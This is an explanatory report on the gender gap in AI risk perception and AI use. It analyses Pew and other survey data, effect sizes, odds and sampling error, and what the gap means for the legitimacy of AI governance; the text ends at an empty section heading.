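# The gender gap in AI risk perception and what it means for governance

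## The gap and the terms used to describe it

The gender gap in AI risk perception is the difference between women and men in how likely and how severe they think harms from artificial intelligence are. In most surveys, women are more concerned about AI than men, expect less benefit from it and use it less often. In the United States, 33% of women and 27% of men expect AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026).

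Most of the people who build AI are men. Women took 26% of new AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new jobs in other occupations, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). They hold about half of the jobs in data annotation, the labelling of examples from which AI systems learn, where median pay is $51,000 a year. But they made up 18% of new "members of technical staff", a common title for engineers and researchers at AI labs and a job with a median listed pay of $223,000. Across 27 countries, women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies, according to LinkedIn data reported by Carrier Management (2026).

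Men also outnumber women in research and advisory roles. They are the majority of AI authors and inventors in every country that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers, and in almost all of them the ratio has stayed flat since 2010. Men hold nearly nine in ten seats on the editorial boards of leading AI journals, according to *Still a Man's World*. In March 2026, The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 members of the president's council of science and technology advisers, two of them women, with more appointments to follow. US news articles cite men as experts on AI 4.3 times as often as women, according to The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI* (2026).

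So the group that worries more, on average, has a smaller role in building, studying and governing AI. Whether that weakens the standing of AI policy depends on the size and causes of the gap in concern. Press reports often obscure both by conflating different quantities.

### Concern, use, exposure and policy preference

Concern means reported worry or pessimism about AI. It rests on risk perception, a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, which is distinct from the harm that researchers later measure. Neither women's nor men's average view of the risk is correct by default. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) warns against treating men's higher use and lower concern as the benchmark. It would be just as hasty to assume that people who worry more judge the risks more accurately.

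The direction of the gap also depends on the type of concern. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compares about 1,150 women and men on nine scales. Women scored higher on "technoparanoia" and fear of a machine revolt, while men scored higher on anxiety about interacting with AI and losing jobs to it.

"Use" can mean having ever tried an AI tool or using one often, and whether a gender gap appears can depend on which is meant. Pew found that 50% of men and 47% of women ever use chatbots, but that 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* (2026) mistakenly reported the 50% and 47% as daily use. People may also misreport their own use. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, yet desktop browsing records showed no statistically significant difference.

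Exposure is how much AI could affect a person's work or life, for good or bad. A person can be exposed without using AI or having an opinion about it. A payroll clerk whose employer buys an AI system has high exposure even if the clerk never opens a chatbot. Stephany and Duszynski point out that women hold a disproportionate share of the clerical and cognitive jobs most exposed to AI, and therefore have both more to gain from the tools and more to lose.

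Policy preference is what a person wants governments, employers or schools to do, and it cannot simply be inferred from how concerned they are. *The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) describes a California survey in which 53% of men and 38% of women supported compulsory AI education in schools. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since a parent worried about AI might want children to learn about it. Likewise, someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast does not necessarily want a law to regulate it.

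### Reading a difference between groups

In the same California survey, 16% of men and 8% of women supported government use of AI for personal or community decisions, and 23% of men and 15% of women supported it for safety and emergency services. Both gaps are 8 percentage points, but men were twice as likely as women to support the first use and about one and a half times as likely to support the second. "Twice as likely" is accurate, but it leaves out that the great majority of both groups did not support that use. The same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference when the shares are small, so readers need both percentages.

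The comparison group also matters. Fortune (2026) wrote that women are twice as likely as men to expect AI to affect them negatively as opposed to positively. Pew's "twice" compares the 33% of women who expected a negative effect with the 17% of women who expected a positive one. Among men, 27% expected a negative effect, so the share of women was 6 percentage points higher, or about a fifth higher in relative terms.

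Where a survey uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no question, the usual summary is a difference between two averages, and averages hide the spread of individual answers. Psychologists therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread:

d = (women's average − men's average) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The two groups' scores overlap by about 92% at 0.2 and 69% at 0.8, according to W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Janet Shibley Hyde Sinks Stereotypes With Data* gives the example of height, where the size of d is about 2.0, and even there many women are taller than many men.

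Most gender gaps in attitudes to AI are fairly small. On the technoparanoia scale, women averaged 3.49 and men 3.27, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the standardized difference (d) is roughly 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman will score higher than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. This difference between the groups is real and may matter across a whole electorate, but gender is little better than chance at predicting what a particular woman thinks.

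The economist Julie Nelson complained that findings in research on attitudes to risk are worded so that they sound like claims about women as a kind. Nelson (2012), in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men*, quotes two colleagues who concluded that "women are indeed more risk averse than men". Nelson (2013) re-analyzed 24 published articles and found that the distributions for men and women generally overlapped by more than 80%.

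Answers to a single question contain a good deal of noise, from misread words or passing moods for example, and averaging many questions cancels some of it. *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men* (Eagly and Revelle, 2022) shows how much this can matter, using everyday behaviours such as ironing and changing fuses. The typical single item gave a d of 0.67, while the same items combined into two scales gave 1.24 and 1.82. A small gap on one survey question can therefore reflect a larger difference in outlook, and it makes little sense to rank a gap from one question against a gap from a twenty-item index.

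### Who answers the questions

Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses (The Next Web, 2026). In such a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how much luck alone might shift the result. Pew's February 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents. If about half were women and half were men, luck can produce a gap of around three points between them even if the population has none, so Pew is right to call 50% and 47% a similar share.

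Opt-in panels consist of people who chose to join, often for small payments. Pollsters weight the answers so that the panel matches the population in age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who enjoy filling in online questionnaires may well be more at ease with AI than other people. This makes an opt-in survey a weak guide to how many people worry about AI. It can be a better guide to the difference between women and men, provided that volunteers of both sexes differ from the general population in about the same way.

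Almost all of this research compares only women and men. Eagly and Revelle note that psychologists rarely report on people who identify as non-binary or transgender. The main obstacle in a general survey is the small number of respondents from these groups. If one adult in a hundred identified as non-binary, a survey of 5,000 would include about 50 non-binary people, and the margin of error on their answers would be about 14 points. The figures for women and men also average over age, race and class, and differences between those groups may be larger than the gender gap.

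### What it takes to explain the gap

Researchers and commentators have proposed at least eight explanations for the concern gap:

- Women may on average dislike gambles more than men do, and so judge an uncertain technology to be riskier.
- Women may give more weight to the harm AI could do to other people and to the environment.
- Women hold more of the jobs that AI is likely to change or replace.
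- Sexual deepfakes, realistic sexual images or videos of real people made with AI and without their consent, mostly target women and girls, a danger UN Women stresses in Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI*.
- Women report knowing less about AI, a pattern that *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* links to stereotypes that keep women out of technical fields.
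- People with less social power, or less trust in the institutions that manage a hazard, may see more danger in many technologies, AI among them.
- Women may distrust systems that, as both women and men told the Shorenstein Center, reflect men's needs better than women's.
- Women choose "don't know" more often in some surveys, California's among them, so part of the gap in optimism may come from how readily people commit to an answer.

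A plausible story is not yet an explanation. To account for the gap, a factor has to differ between women and men, it has to predict concern among people of the same gender, and the gap has to shrink when researchers hold the factor constant, that is, when they compare women and men who are alike in it. In the simplest case the arithmetic is:

total gap = (difference in the factor × effect of the factor on concern) + remainder

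As a hypothetical example, suppose women average half a point higher than men on a ten-point scale of concern and one point higher on a measure of risk aversion. If each point of risk aversion is associated with 0.2 points more concern, risk aversion accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 points, or 40% of the gap, leaving 0.3 points unexplained. Risk aversion would explain none of the gap if women and men had the same average level of it, or if it were unrelated to concern.

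Studies tend to explain only part of the gender gap. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* reports that, in a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians, attitudes to risk and exposure to AI "help explain" why women are more sceptical, which leaves room for other causes. In the research that Stephany and Duszynski review, education explains little of the gap in AI use, and age and seniority at work explain only part of it.

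Passing the test does not prove causation. People may worry about AI because they seldom use it, or seldom use it because they worry, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey taken at one moment. The test can also miss a factor that is equally common among women and men but affects them differently. Stephany and Duszynski found something close to this in Britain, where worry about AI's effects on society predicted women's use of AI better than men's.

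Explaining the gap is not a reason to dismiss it. If differences in job exposure accounted for all of it, women's greater concern would look like a response to their circumstances. If differences in knowledge did, it would still be unclear whether better-informed people worry less because they understand the risks or because people who like AI are more likely to read about it.

### Representation and legitimacy

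Political theorists distinguish descriptive from substantive representation. A body is descriptively representative when its members resemble the population in traits such as gender, which can be checked by counting. New Zealand's Ministry for Women (2026) does this count every year, and reports that women hold 50.2% of roles on public boards and committees, against a target of 50%. A body represents a group substantively when it acts for the group's interests and views, whoever its members are. For example, a parliament with few women would represent women substantively if it outlawed sexual deepfakes because women's organisations asked it to.

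Women's and men's opinions overlap, so it is risky to infer a person's opinion of AI from their gender. A woman on an advisory panel may be less worried about AI than a man on the same panel, and women who have made careers in AI may differ from other women. The British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel calls itself diverse in GDS (2026), a post on the Government Digital Service's blog, but adds that it cannot represent the varied interests of all the communities that AI in public services affects. Still, a panel without women may never hear of problems that women would have raised, which is why many people who care mainly about whether a panel addresses women's concerns also care how many of its members are women.

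Legitimacy is the standing that gives those affected by a decision reason to accept it. It can come from who took part, how the decision was made or what it achieved, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy. Women in Digital's *Where are the women* appeals to input legitimacy when it asks the Australian government's new Office of AI to include women as it sets priorities, rather than consult them afterwards. A regulator that publishes its evidence and answers objections relies on throughput legitimacy. A law against sexual deepfakes gains output legitimacy if the images are removed quickly and fewer people make them.

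A decision can be strong on one of these counts and weak on another. For example, experts meeting in private may write a rule that works without any public participation. A shortage of women among AI policymakers is most directly a problem of participation. It is also a problem of results if the policy leaves out harms that women face or care about.

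## Concern about AI in the United States: the Pew surveys, 2021 to 2026

Much of the best evidence on the size of the concern gap in the United States comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization that has surveyed the public about AI every year since 2021.

### The February 2026 survey

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 adults from Pew's probability panel, including 2,664 women and 2,397 men. About 96% answered online, and the rest spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

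Of the panel members Pew invited, 87% took part, but most people Pew first contacts never get that far. About 12% respond to the recruitment survey, 74% of those agree to join the panel, and 40% of those who agree are still active. Multiplied together, the four rates come to 3%. The sample therefore starts out random, but those who remain are largely people willing to keep answering surveys. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, race, party, past vote and frequency of internet use, among other traits. Weighting on internet use is important here because people who are seldom online are hard to recruit and probably warier of AI.

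Pew asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, first for society and then for the respondent personally. It also asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace.

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact on society** | | |
| Positive | 22% | 11% |
| Negative | 36% | 43% |
| Equally positive and negative | 30% | 31% |
| Not sure | 12% | 15% |
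| **Impact on them personally** | | |
| Positive | 29% | 17% |
| Negative | 27% | 33% |
| Equally positive and negative | 27% | 27% |
| Not sure | 16% | 22% |
| **Speed of AI's advance** | | |
| Too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| At about the right pace | 23% | 14% |
| Too slowly | 3% | 1% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% |

The margin of error is 2.3 points for men and 2.1 for women. For the difference between them it is about:

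√(2.3² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.1 points

Luck in sampling is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gaps in optimism, in pessimism or on speed.

Subtracting the negative share from the positive share gives a net score. For society, the scores are:

men: 22 − 36 = −14

women: 11 − 43 = −32

Men and women are both pessimistic on balance, women by 18 points more. Women's lower optimism accounts for 11 of those points and their greater pessimism for 7. The gap on the personal question is also 18 points (+2 for men, −16 for women), with 12 points due to women's lower optimism and 6 to their greater pessimism.

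Women and men differ more in optimism about AI than in pessimism, especially in relative terms. Women are half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society, but only about a fifth more likely to expect it to be bad. If opinion in each group follows a bell curve, the standardized difference (d) is about 0.45 for optimism and 0.2 for pessimism.

Some of this imbalance arises because women answer "not sure" more often than men. Among people who gave a definite answer about society, the gap is 12 points in optimism and 10 in pessimism.

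Pew Research Center republished the gender results in October 2026 as an excerpt from the earlier study, based on the same February interviews.

### The trend since 2021

Pew's longest series on attitudes to AI uses a different question. It asks people how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life: mainly concerned, mainly excited, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results for all adults:

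| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Pew changed its survey method twice. In 2021, respondents read a definition of AI and then answered about "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew dropped that wording in 2022 and added some telephone interviews after June 2024. The large rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Neither change in method coincides with the rise, so it is probably real.

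In the 2021 survey, 22% of men and 13% of women were more excited than concerned about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments*. By June 2025 the shares had fallen to 13% and 8%, as Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The gap narrowed from 9 points to 5, mainly because the share fell by about two-fifths in both groups. Men were still about 1.6 times as likely as women to be more excited than concerned.

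The 2025 survey also complicates the finding about optimism. In it, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited, so the gap was 10 points in concern and only 5 in excitement, the opposite of the pattern in February 2026. More men than women (42% against 36%) chose "equally concerned and excited". Whether the gap appears mainly as less optimism or more worry among women seems to depend on the question and on who chooses the middle option, though the overall gap runs in the same direction in either case.

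In 2021, men were also more likely than women to say that technology in general had had a mostly positive effect on society (54% versus 42%). Some of the gap in concern about AI may therefore reflect views of technology that people held before they had thought much about AI. Men and women differed more over driverless cars than over AI in general, with 37% of men and 17% of women saying the cars were a good idea for society. Pew found that gender still predicted views of AI and technology after it accounted for party, education, race and ethnicity.

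### Gender compared with party, age and education

The table below uses the net scores from February 2026. For age, income and race, it compares the groups furthest apart on the question about society.

| Groups compared | Society | Gap | Personally | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −32 and −14 | 18 | −16 and +2 | 18 |
| Democrats and Republicans | −29 and −18 | 11 | −12 and −4 | 8 |
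| Under 30 and 50 to 64 | −34 and −20 | 14 | −17 and −4 | 13 |
| Lower and upper income | −26 and −10 | 16 | −15 and +10 | 25 |
| White and Asian | −28 and +6 | 34 | −12 and +21 | 33 |

The gender gap is wider than the gaps between parties or age groups. Income divides people more than gender does when they think about their own lives, possibly because people with more money expect to gain more. The widest gap is between white and Asian adults, though the Asian figures cover only English speakers and each percentage has a margin of error of 5.6 points. Asian Americans are also a small part of the population, whereas men and women each make up about half of the electorate.

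The June 2025 survey provides the best comparison by education. Kennedy and colleagues found that 54% of adults with a high school diploma or less were more concerned than excited, against 43% of those with a postgraduate degree. That 11-point gap is about as large as the survey's gender gap. The gap between the oldest and youngest adults was 9 points, and the gap between the parties was only 1 point. People who seldom interact with AI were 20 points more likely to be concerned than those who do so several times a day, although it is unclear which causes which.

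Gender has also been a steadier divide than age or party. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and older were mainly concerned about AI. By June 2026 the shares were 55% and 59%, so the gap had shrunk from 20 points to 4. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, with a Republican in the White House, the gap had reversed, with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats expressing little or no confidence. Women have consistently viewed AI more negatively than men across Pew's surveys, and Pew has found similar differences among teenagers and AI experts.

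These figures also allow a rough test of one proposed explanation, that women worry more because they know less about AI. In February 2026, 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard or read a lot about it. The net score for society was −19 among people who had heard a lot and −28 among those who had heard a little, a difference of 9 points. If awareness matters equally for women and men, the part of the gap that it accounts for is:

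(0.55 − 0.41) × 9 ≈ 1.3 points

Familiarity with AI alone explains very little of the gender gap, accounting for 1.3 of the 18 points here and 1.7 points on the personal question. A proper test of knowledge might explain more, because having heard a lot about AI is not the same as understanding it.

### The Morgan Stanley poll

The investment bank Morgan Stanley polled 2,000 consumers in late September 2026 and found a much warmer view of AI than Pew did. The net score was +30 among men and −1 among women, according to the Axios article *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026). Pew's net score for society was −24 among all adults.

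Morgan Stanley asked people for their overall perception of AI, while Pew asked them to forecast its effects over 20 years. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to damage society. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said that they hurt it. The net score was −24 when respondents forecast AI's effect on society and −8 when they forecast its effect on themselves. It could well be higher still if they were asked about the present.

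The age patterns support this reading. Morgan Stanley found a net score of about +25 among people under 55 and −14 among older people. In Pew's forecasts, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic. They are also among the heaviest users of chatbots, so many of them plausibly like the tools but fear the consequences.

Another commercial poll that asked about feelings also found more enthusiasm than Pew did. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 25% of men and 12% of women feel very positively about AI. In Pew's survey, only 4% of all adults expected AI to have a very positive effect on society, and 6% on themselves. But 36% of Morning Consult's respondents did not trust AI at all.

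The respondents may also differ. Peck does not say how Morgan Stanley recruited the consumers it surveyed. If the bank used an opt-in online panel, as market researchers often do, that could also have raised the scores.

The bank's poll also shows a wider gap between men and women, at 31 points against Pew's 18, but this does not necessarily mean that they disagree more than Pew found. On the question about society, 42% of men and 46% of women told Pew that the effects would be equally good and bad or that they were not sure. Among those who took a side, the net scores were −24 for men and −59 for women, a gap of 35 points. A poll that makes it harder to give a neutral or unsure answer will tend to show a wider gap. But it will not make the answers more positive, so the more positive scores in the bank's poll must come from the question, the sample or both.

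Women's net score in the Morgan Stanley poll changed from +6 in April, while men's stayed roughly steady. If each poll included about 1,000 women, sampling error could produce a change of this size, so it is too early to call it a trend.

Morgan Stanley also asked people with negative views for their reasons. More women than men objected to a data centre near their home (44% against 36%), while more men mentioned data privacy (49% against 39%). About equal shares of women and men mentioned scams and misinformation. Slightly more women than men (57% against 54%) said that AI was developing too quickly without enough safeguards, but this difference is too small to mean much in samples of this size.

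Among people who dislike AI, men cited privacy more often than women (49% to 39%), but this does not show that men in general worry more about privacy, because more women than men dislike AI. If everyone in the poll had given either a positive or a negative answer, the net scores would mean that 35% of men and about 50% of women were negative. Men who disliked AI and cited privacy would then be 17% of all men (49% of 35%), and the equivalent group would be 20% of all women (39% of 50%).

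### Where the gap is small or absent

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys from the first half of 2025 that asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

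The gender gap is common but far from universal. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in "many" countries according to the overview, but in "some" according to the chapter on the question, *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, a wider gap than the 10 points in the United States that year. The chapter gives no example of a country where men were more concerned.

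A country without a reported gap may still have a small one. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 people in 24 countries, about 1,200 in each, so a gap of less than about six points could easily go undetected. Comparisons between countries also mix survey methods, since Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, in person in ten, and mostly through online panels in the United States and Australia.

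In some places, gender matters much less than age. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is larger than any gender gap in the American surveys.

Within a single country, the gap can appear or vanish depending on which harm the pollster names. Grutzik (2025), in *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed an October 2025 poll of 803 adults in Maryland, which covered seven possible harms. The figures are the shares who were "very" concerned:

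| Possible harm | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing human jobs | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Effects on education and critical thinking | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| Environmental impact of data centres | 63% | 51% | 12 |
| Facial recognition in law enforcement | 54% | 43% | 11 |
| Decline in personal connections | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 |

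With roughly 400 women and 400 men, the margin of error on each gap is about seven points. The differences on jobs and education are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the slight reversal on misinformation could be. There is also little room for a gap when more than 80% of both groups are very concerned.

### "Not sure" answers, scales and wording

Women were already answering "not sure" more often than men in 2021, when 46% of women and 35% of men were unsure whether anyone could design AI programs that consistently make fair decisions.

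In February 2026, 16% of men and 22% of women were unsure how AI would affect them personally. If the unsure men were as optimistic as the men who gave an answer, the optimistic share of men would rise from 29% to about 35%. For women to match that, about four in five of the unsure women would have to be optimists, whereas the proportion among women who gave an answer was closer to one in five. Uncertainty can therefore explain why the gap looks larger in optimism than in pessimism, but not why there is a gap at all.

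A difference in how women and men use rating scales does not seem to explain the gap. If men avoided strong words such as "very concerned", they would look calmer than women even if they felt the same, but in Maryland this should have produced a gap on every harm. Some harms showed no gap, including personal connections, where only a little over half of each group was very concerned, leaving plenty of room for a difference. Gottfried and colleagues also combine "very" and "somewhat" when comparing women and men, so a reluctance to choose the strongest word would not affect their results.

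The balance between concern and excitement is a poor measure of risk perception on its own. A person who is "more concerned than excited" may see great danger in AI, or may see modest danger and no benefit. Kennedy and colleagues found that people with postgraduate degrees were less likely to be mainly concerned than those with a high school diploma or less, yet more of them rated AI's risks to society as high (61%, compared with 51% of the less educated group). They also saw more benefits, and fewer of them were unsure. Similarly, the surveys show that women see a worse balance of good and bad in AI than men do, which is not quite the same as seeing larger risks.

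"Equally positive and negative" is ambiguous too. One person may choose it because they expect AI to both cure diseases and destroy jobs, and another because they expect AI not to change much.

### What the gap would mean in a vote

On some questions, the mix of women and men in an electorate would matter. Men are almost evenly split on whether AI will be good or bad for them personally (29% to 27%), while women are nearly twice as likely to expect harm as benefit. An assembly that reflected women's opinions would therefore be clearly more pessimistic than one that reflected men's.

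The gender mix of a legislature would hardly affect its view on the speed of AI, because majorities of both men (58%) and women (68%) say that AI is advancing too quickly. In a chamber that was three-quarters male and otherwise typical of the public, about 61% of members would hold that view, compared with 63% of all adults. If most members of a real legislature or advisory body thought that the pace was about right or too slow, they would disagree with most men as well as most women.

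## Use of AI: a review of 18 studies and the data since

Men use AI more than women in most countries, and a common explanation for women's greater concern about AI is that they have less experience with it. Recent US data allow a rough test of this explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of women who had used a chatbot almost caught up with the share of men, so if experience were the main cause, the concern gap should also have narrowed considerably.

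### What "20% less likely" means

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people. It found that men used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, more than women did in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations.

The team searched Google Scholar for studies that recorded both AI use and gender, according to *Are Women Missing Out on AI*, an essay on an earlier version of the review that covered 16 studies. Participants included Danish workers, American professionals and Kenyan entrepreneurs. Men used AI more than women in 15 of the 16 studies. In the remaining study, slightly more women than men in tech jobs used generative AI at work more than once a week, as the workplace publication Charter reported. Because the samples were so varied, a single unusual survey is unlikely to explain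 the result. But the studies recruited people differently and did not all define "use" the same way, so the combined figure is not an estimate for the world's population.

Women had 22% lower odds of using generative AI across 12 of the studies, according to Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who do not:

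odds = p / (1 − p)

The "20%" in the headline is about right where few people use AI but too high where about half do. If 10% of men use AI, 22% lower odds mean that about 8% of women do, which makes women 20% less likely to use it. If 50% of men use it, the same reduction in odds means that about 44% of women do, which makes them only 12% less likely.

In 2026, three of the same researchers extended the review to 76 sources covering more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026) reports in *Harvard Research* that among roughly 319,000 respondents, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. In relative terms, men were 22% more likely than women to use AI, women were 18% less likely than men, and women's odds of using it were 29% lower. The relative gap has narrowed over the years but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025.

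The 2024 review also used web traffic, which does not depend on people's memory or candour. Between November 2022 and May 2024, women made up about 42% of visitors to ChatGPT's website, a similar share of visitors to the search tool Perplexity and 31% of visitors to Anthropic's Claude. They accounted for only 27% of downloads of the ChatGPT app. A 42% share means that about 28% fewer women than men visited ChatGPT's website. These figures are estimates, since traffic analysts cannot directly observe who is visiting a site. Still, they make it hard to attribute the early gap solely to how people answered surveys.

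### An equal offer in Kenya

To test whether women use AI less because fewer of them have had the chance, researchers offered 17,541 Facebook users in Kenya an opportunity to try ChatGPT, with guidance on how to get it. Women were still 13.1% less likely than men to take up the tool, Jackson reports. In a smaller test, 640 small-business owners received access to an AI mentor on WhatsApp, and women were 14% less likely to ask it for advice.

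The 13% gap in Kenya and the 22% gap in the review are not directly comparable, because the first is a difference in likelihood and the second is a difference in odds. If half of the men in Kenya had accepted the offer, a 13.1% lower likelihood would mean that 43% of women had, and women's odds would be about 23% lower than men's, close to the 22% in the review. If only a tenth of men had accepted, women's odds would be 14% lower. The people studied also differed, so we cannot tell from the two percentages how much of the gap access explains.

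The test shows that giving men and women the same invitation is not enough to make them use AI equally. Otis and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that they had "equalized" access, and in another that they had "improved" it. "Improved" is more accurate because, although everyone got the same offer, some people will have had less free time, a worse phone, or more reason to distrust an unexpected offer on Facebook.

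### Ever using AI and using it often

In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women in the United States had used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center. By February 2026, men's use had risen 11 points to 50%, and women's had risen 19 points to 47%.

Pew changed its question in between. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. The change may have affected the size of the gap, but a new wording is unlikely to account for a rise of 19 points. The other measures from February 2026 are less even:

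| US adults who | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% |
| Use a chatbot daily | 27% | 20% |
| Ever use ChatGPT | 44% | 44% |
| Ever use Gemini | 29% | 20% |
| Ever use Copilot | 22% | 13% |
| Ever use Claude | 9% | 4% |
| Use chatbots for work tasks (employed adults) | 40% | 35% |
| Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 8% | 11% |
| Think chatbots help their productivity | 35% | 25% |

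Among people who use chatbots, 54% of men and 43% of women use them every day. Male users have also tried more of the seven chatbots that Pew listed, an average of about 2.6 compared with about 2.2 for female users. ChatGPT accounts for much of the convergence, and a researcher who looked only at ChatGPT would conclude that the gap had closed.

OpenAI's own records also suggest that the gender gap in ChatGPT use has narrowed. The company does not ask for users' gender, so it classifies first names as typically masculine or typically feminine and leaves out the unclear ones. It estimated that as many as 80% of users were male in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that users with feminine names made up 37% of those classified in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Their share was still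 over half in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

First names indicate gender only roughly, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its product appeals to everyone. The figures also cover only accounts that individuals manage, excluding business subscriptions and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that they therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Since men hold most technical jobs, the share of women across all of OpenAI's products may well be lower. But Pew found the same balance for ChatGPT in a random sample in the United States, which makes a large error in the name data less likely.

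The Shorenstein Center, a media and politics research centre at Harvard, compared its survey answers with desktop browsing records, which showed no significant gap between men and women in whether they had used AI at all. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%. For someone who browses for three hours a day, that is about eight minutes against five. The records leave out phones, and the actual gap in minutes may be different because women and men may browse for different lengths of time. Even so, the gap in heavy use cannot come from men exaggerating in a questionnaire. Ethier reports that in the 2026 review, women also spent less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools, and the difference was growing for the most advanced products.

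Outside the United States the pattern varies. In Britain, Stephany and Duszynski found that frequent personal use of AI rose between 2023 and 2024 from 14.3% to 20.4% among men and from 9.7% to 14.7% among women. The gap widened from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms, as women's rate rose from 68% of men's to 72%. The gap in use at work narrowed on both measures, from 3.5 points to 2.2. In Ukraine, 69% of women used AI, compared with 59% of men, according to *Чоловіки чи жінки* ("Men or women"), a July 2026 report by the news site 24 Канал.

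### Familiarity and confidence

More American men than women say they have heard a lot about chatbots (48% against 38%) and feel very or extremely confident using them (22% against 15%), according to Pew Research Center. A lack of knowledge or confidence may well keep people from using a tool, but it may also come from not having used the tool much.

Self-reports are an unreliable measure of knowledge. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, 53% of men said they recognised two made-up AI executives, according to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026). Men were more likely than women to make such claims. The gender gap in factual knowledge was much smaller than the gap in confidence, so some of the difference in "familiarity" reflects how readily men and women claim to know things.

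The most detailed evidence on confidence comes from Norway. For *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at a leading business school between November 2023 and April 2024. They showed the students a picture of an optical illusion, asked them to write a question that would get ChatGPT to name it, and ran each question 50 times. Men's questions succeeded 37% of the time and women's 28%, though this may be because men recognised the illusion more often. Among the men, 81% had at least some confidence in their question, compared with 60% of the women.

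Among students in each of the top three fifths by admission grades, fewer than 55% of women used AI regularly, compared with at least 75% of men. In the bottom two fifths, women used it about as much as men did. Lack of skill does not explain why the strongest female students avoided AI, because in the top fifth women's questions worked more often than men's (46% against 39%).

Across all students, 76% of men and 61% of women used AI occasionally or all the time. The 15-point gap fell to 0.8 points when the researchers compared students with similar backgrounds, attitudes and experience of AI. These factors may not fully explain the gap, because the attitudes included whether students enjoyed ChatGPT and found it useful. People who enjoy a tool use it more, but using it a lot also leads people to enjoy it, and the researchers warn that these factors could be consequences of use. A German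 study that held age, education, income, job, skills and attitudes constant still found an 8% gap in use, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital gender gap AI persists*.

Free time is another possible explanation. Delecourt suggested to Charter that women with more housework and childcare have less spare time to try a tool that often disappoints at first, but called this speculation. Italian data fit the idea. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) finds that the gap is larger among older people and that women use chatbots mostly for work or study.

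### Training and encouragement at work

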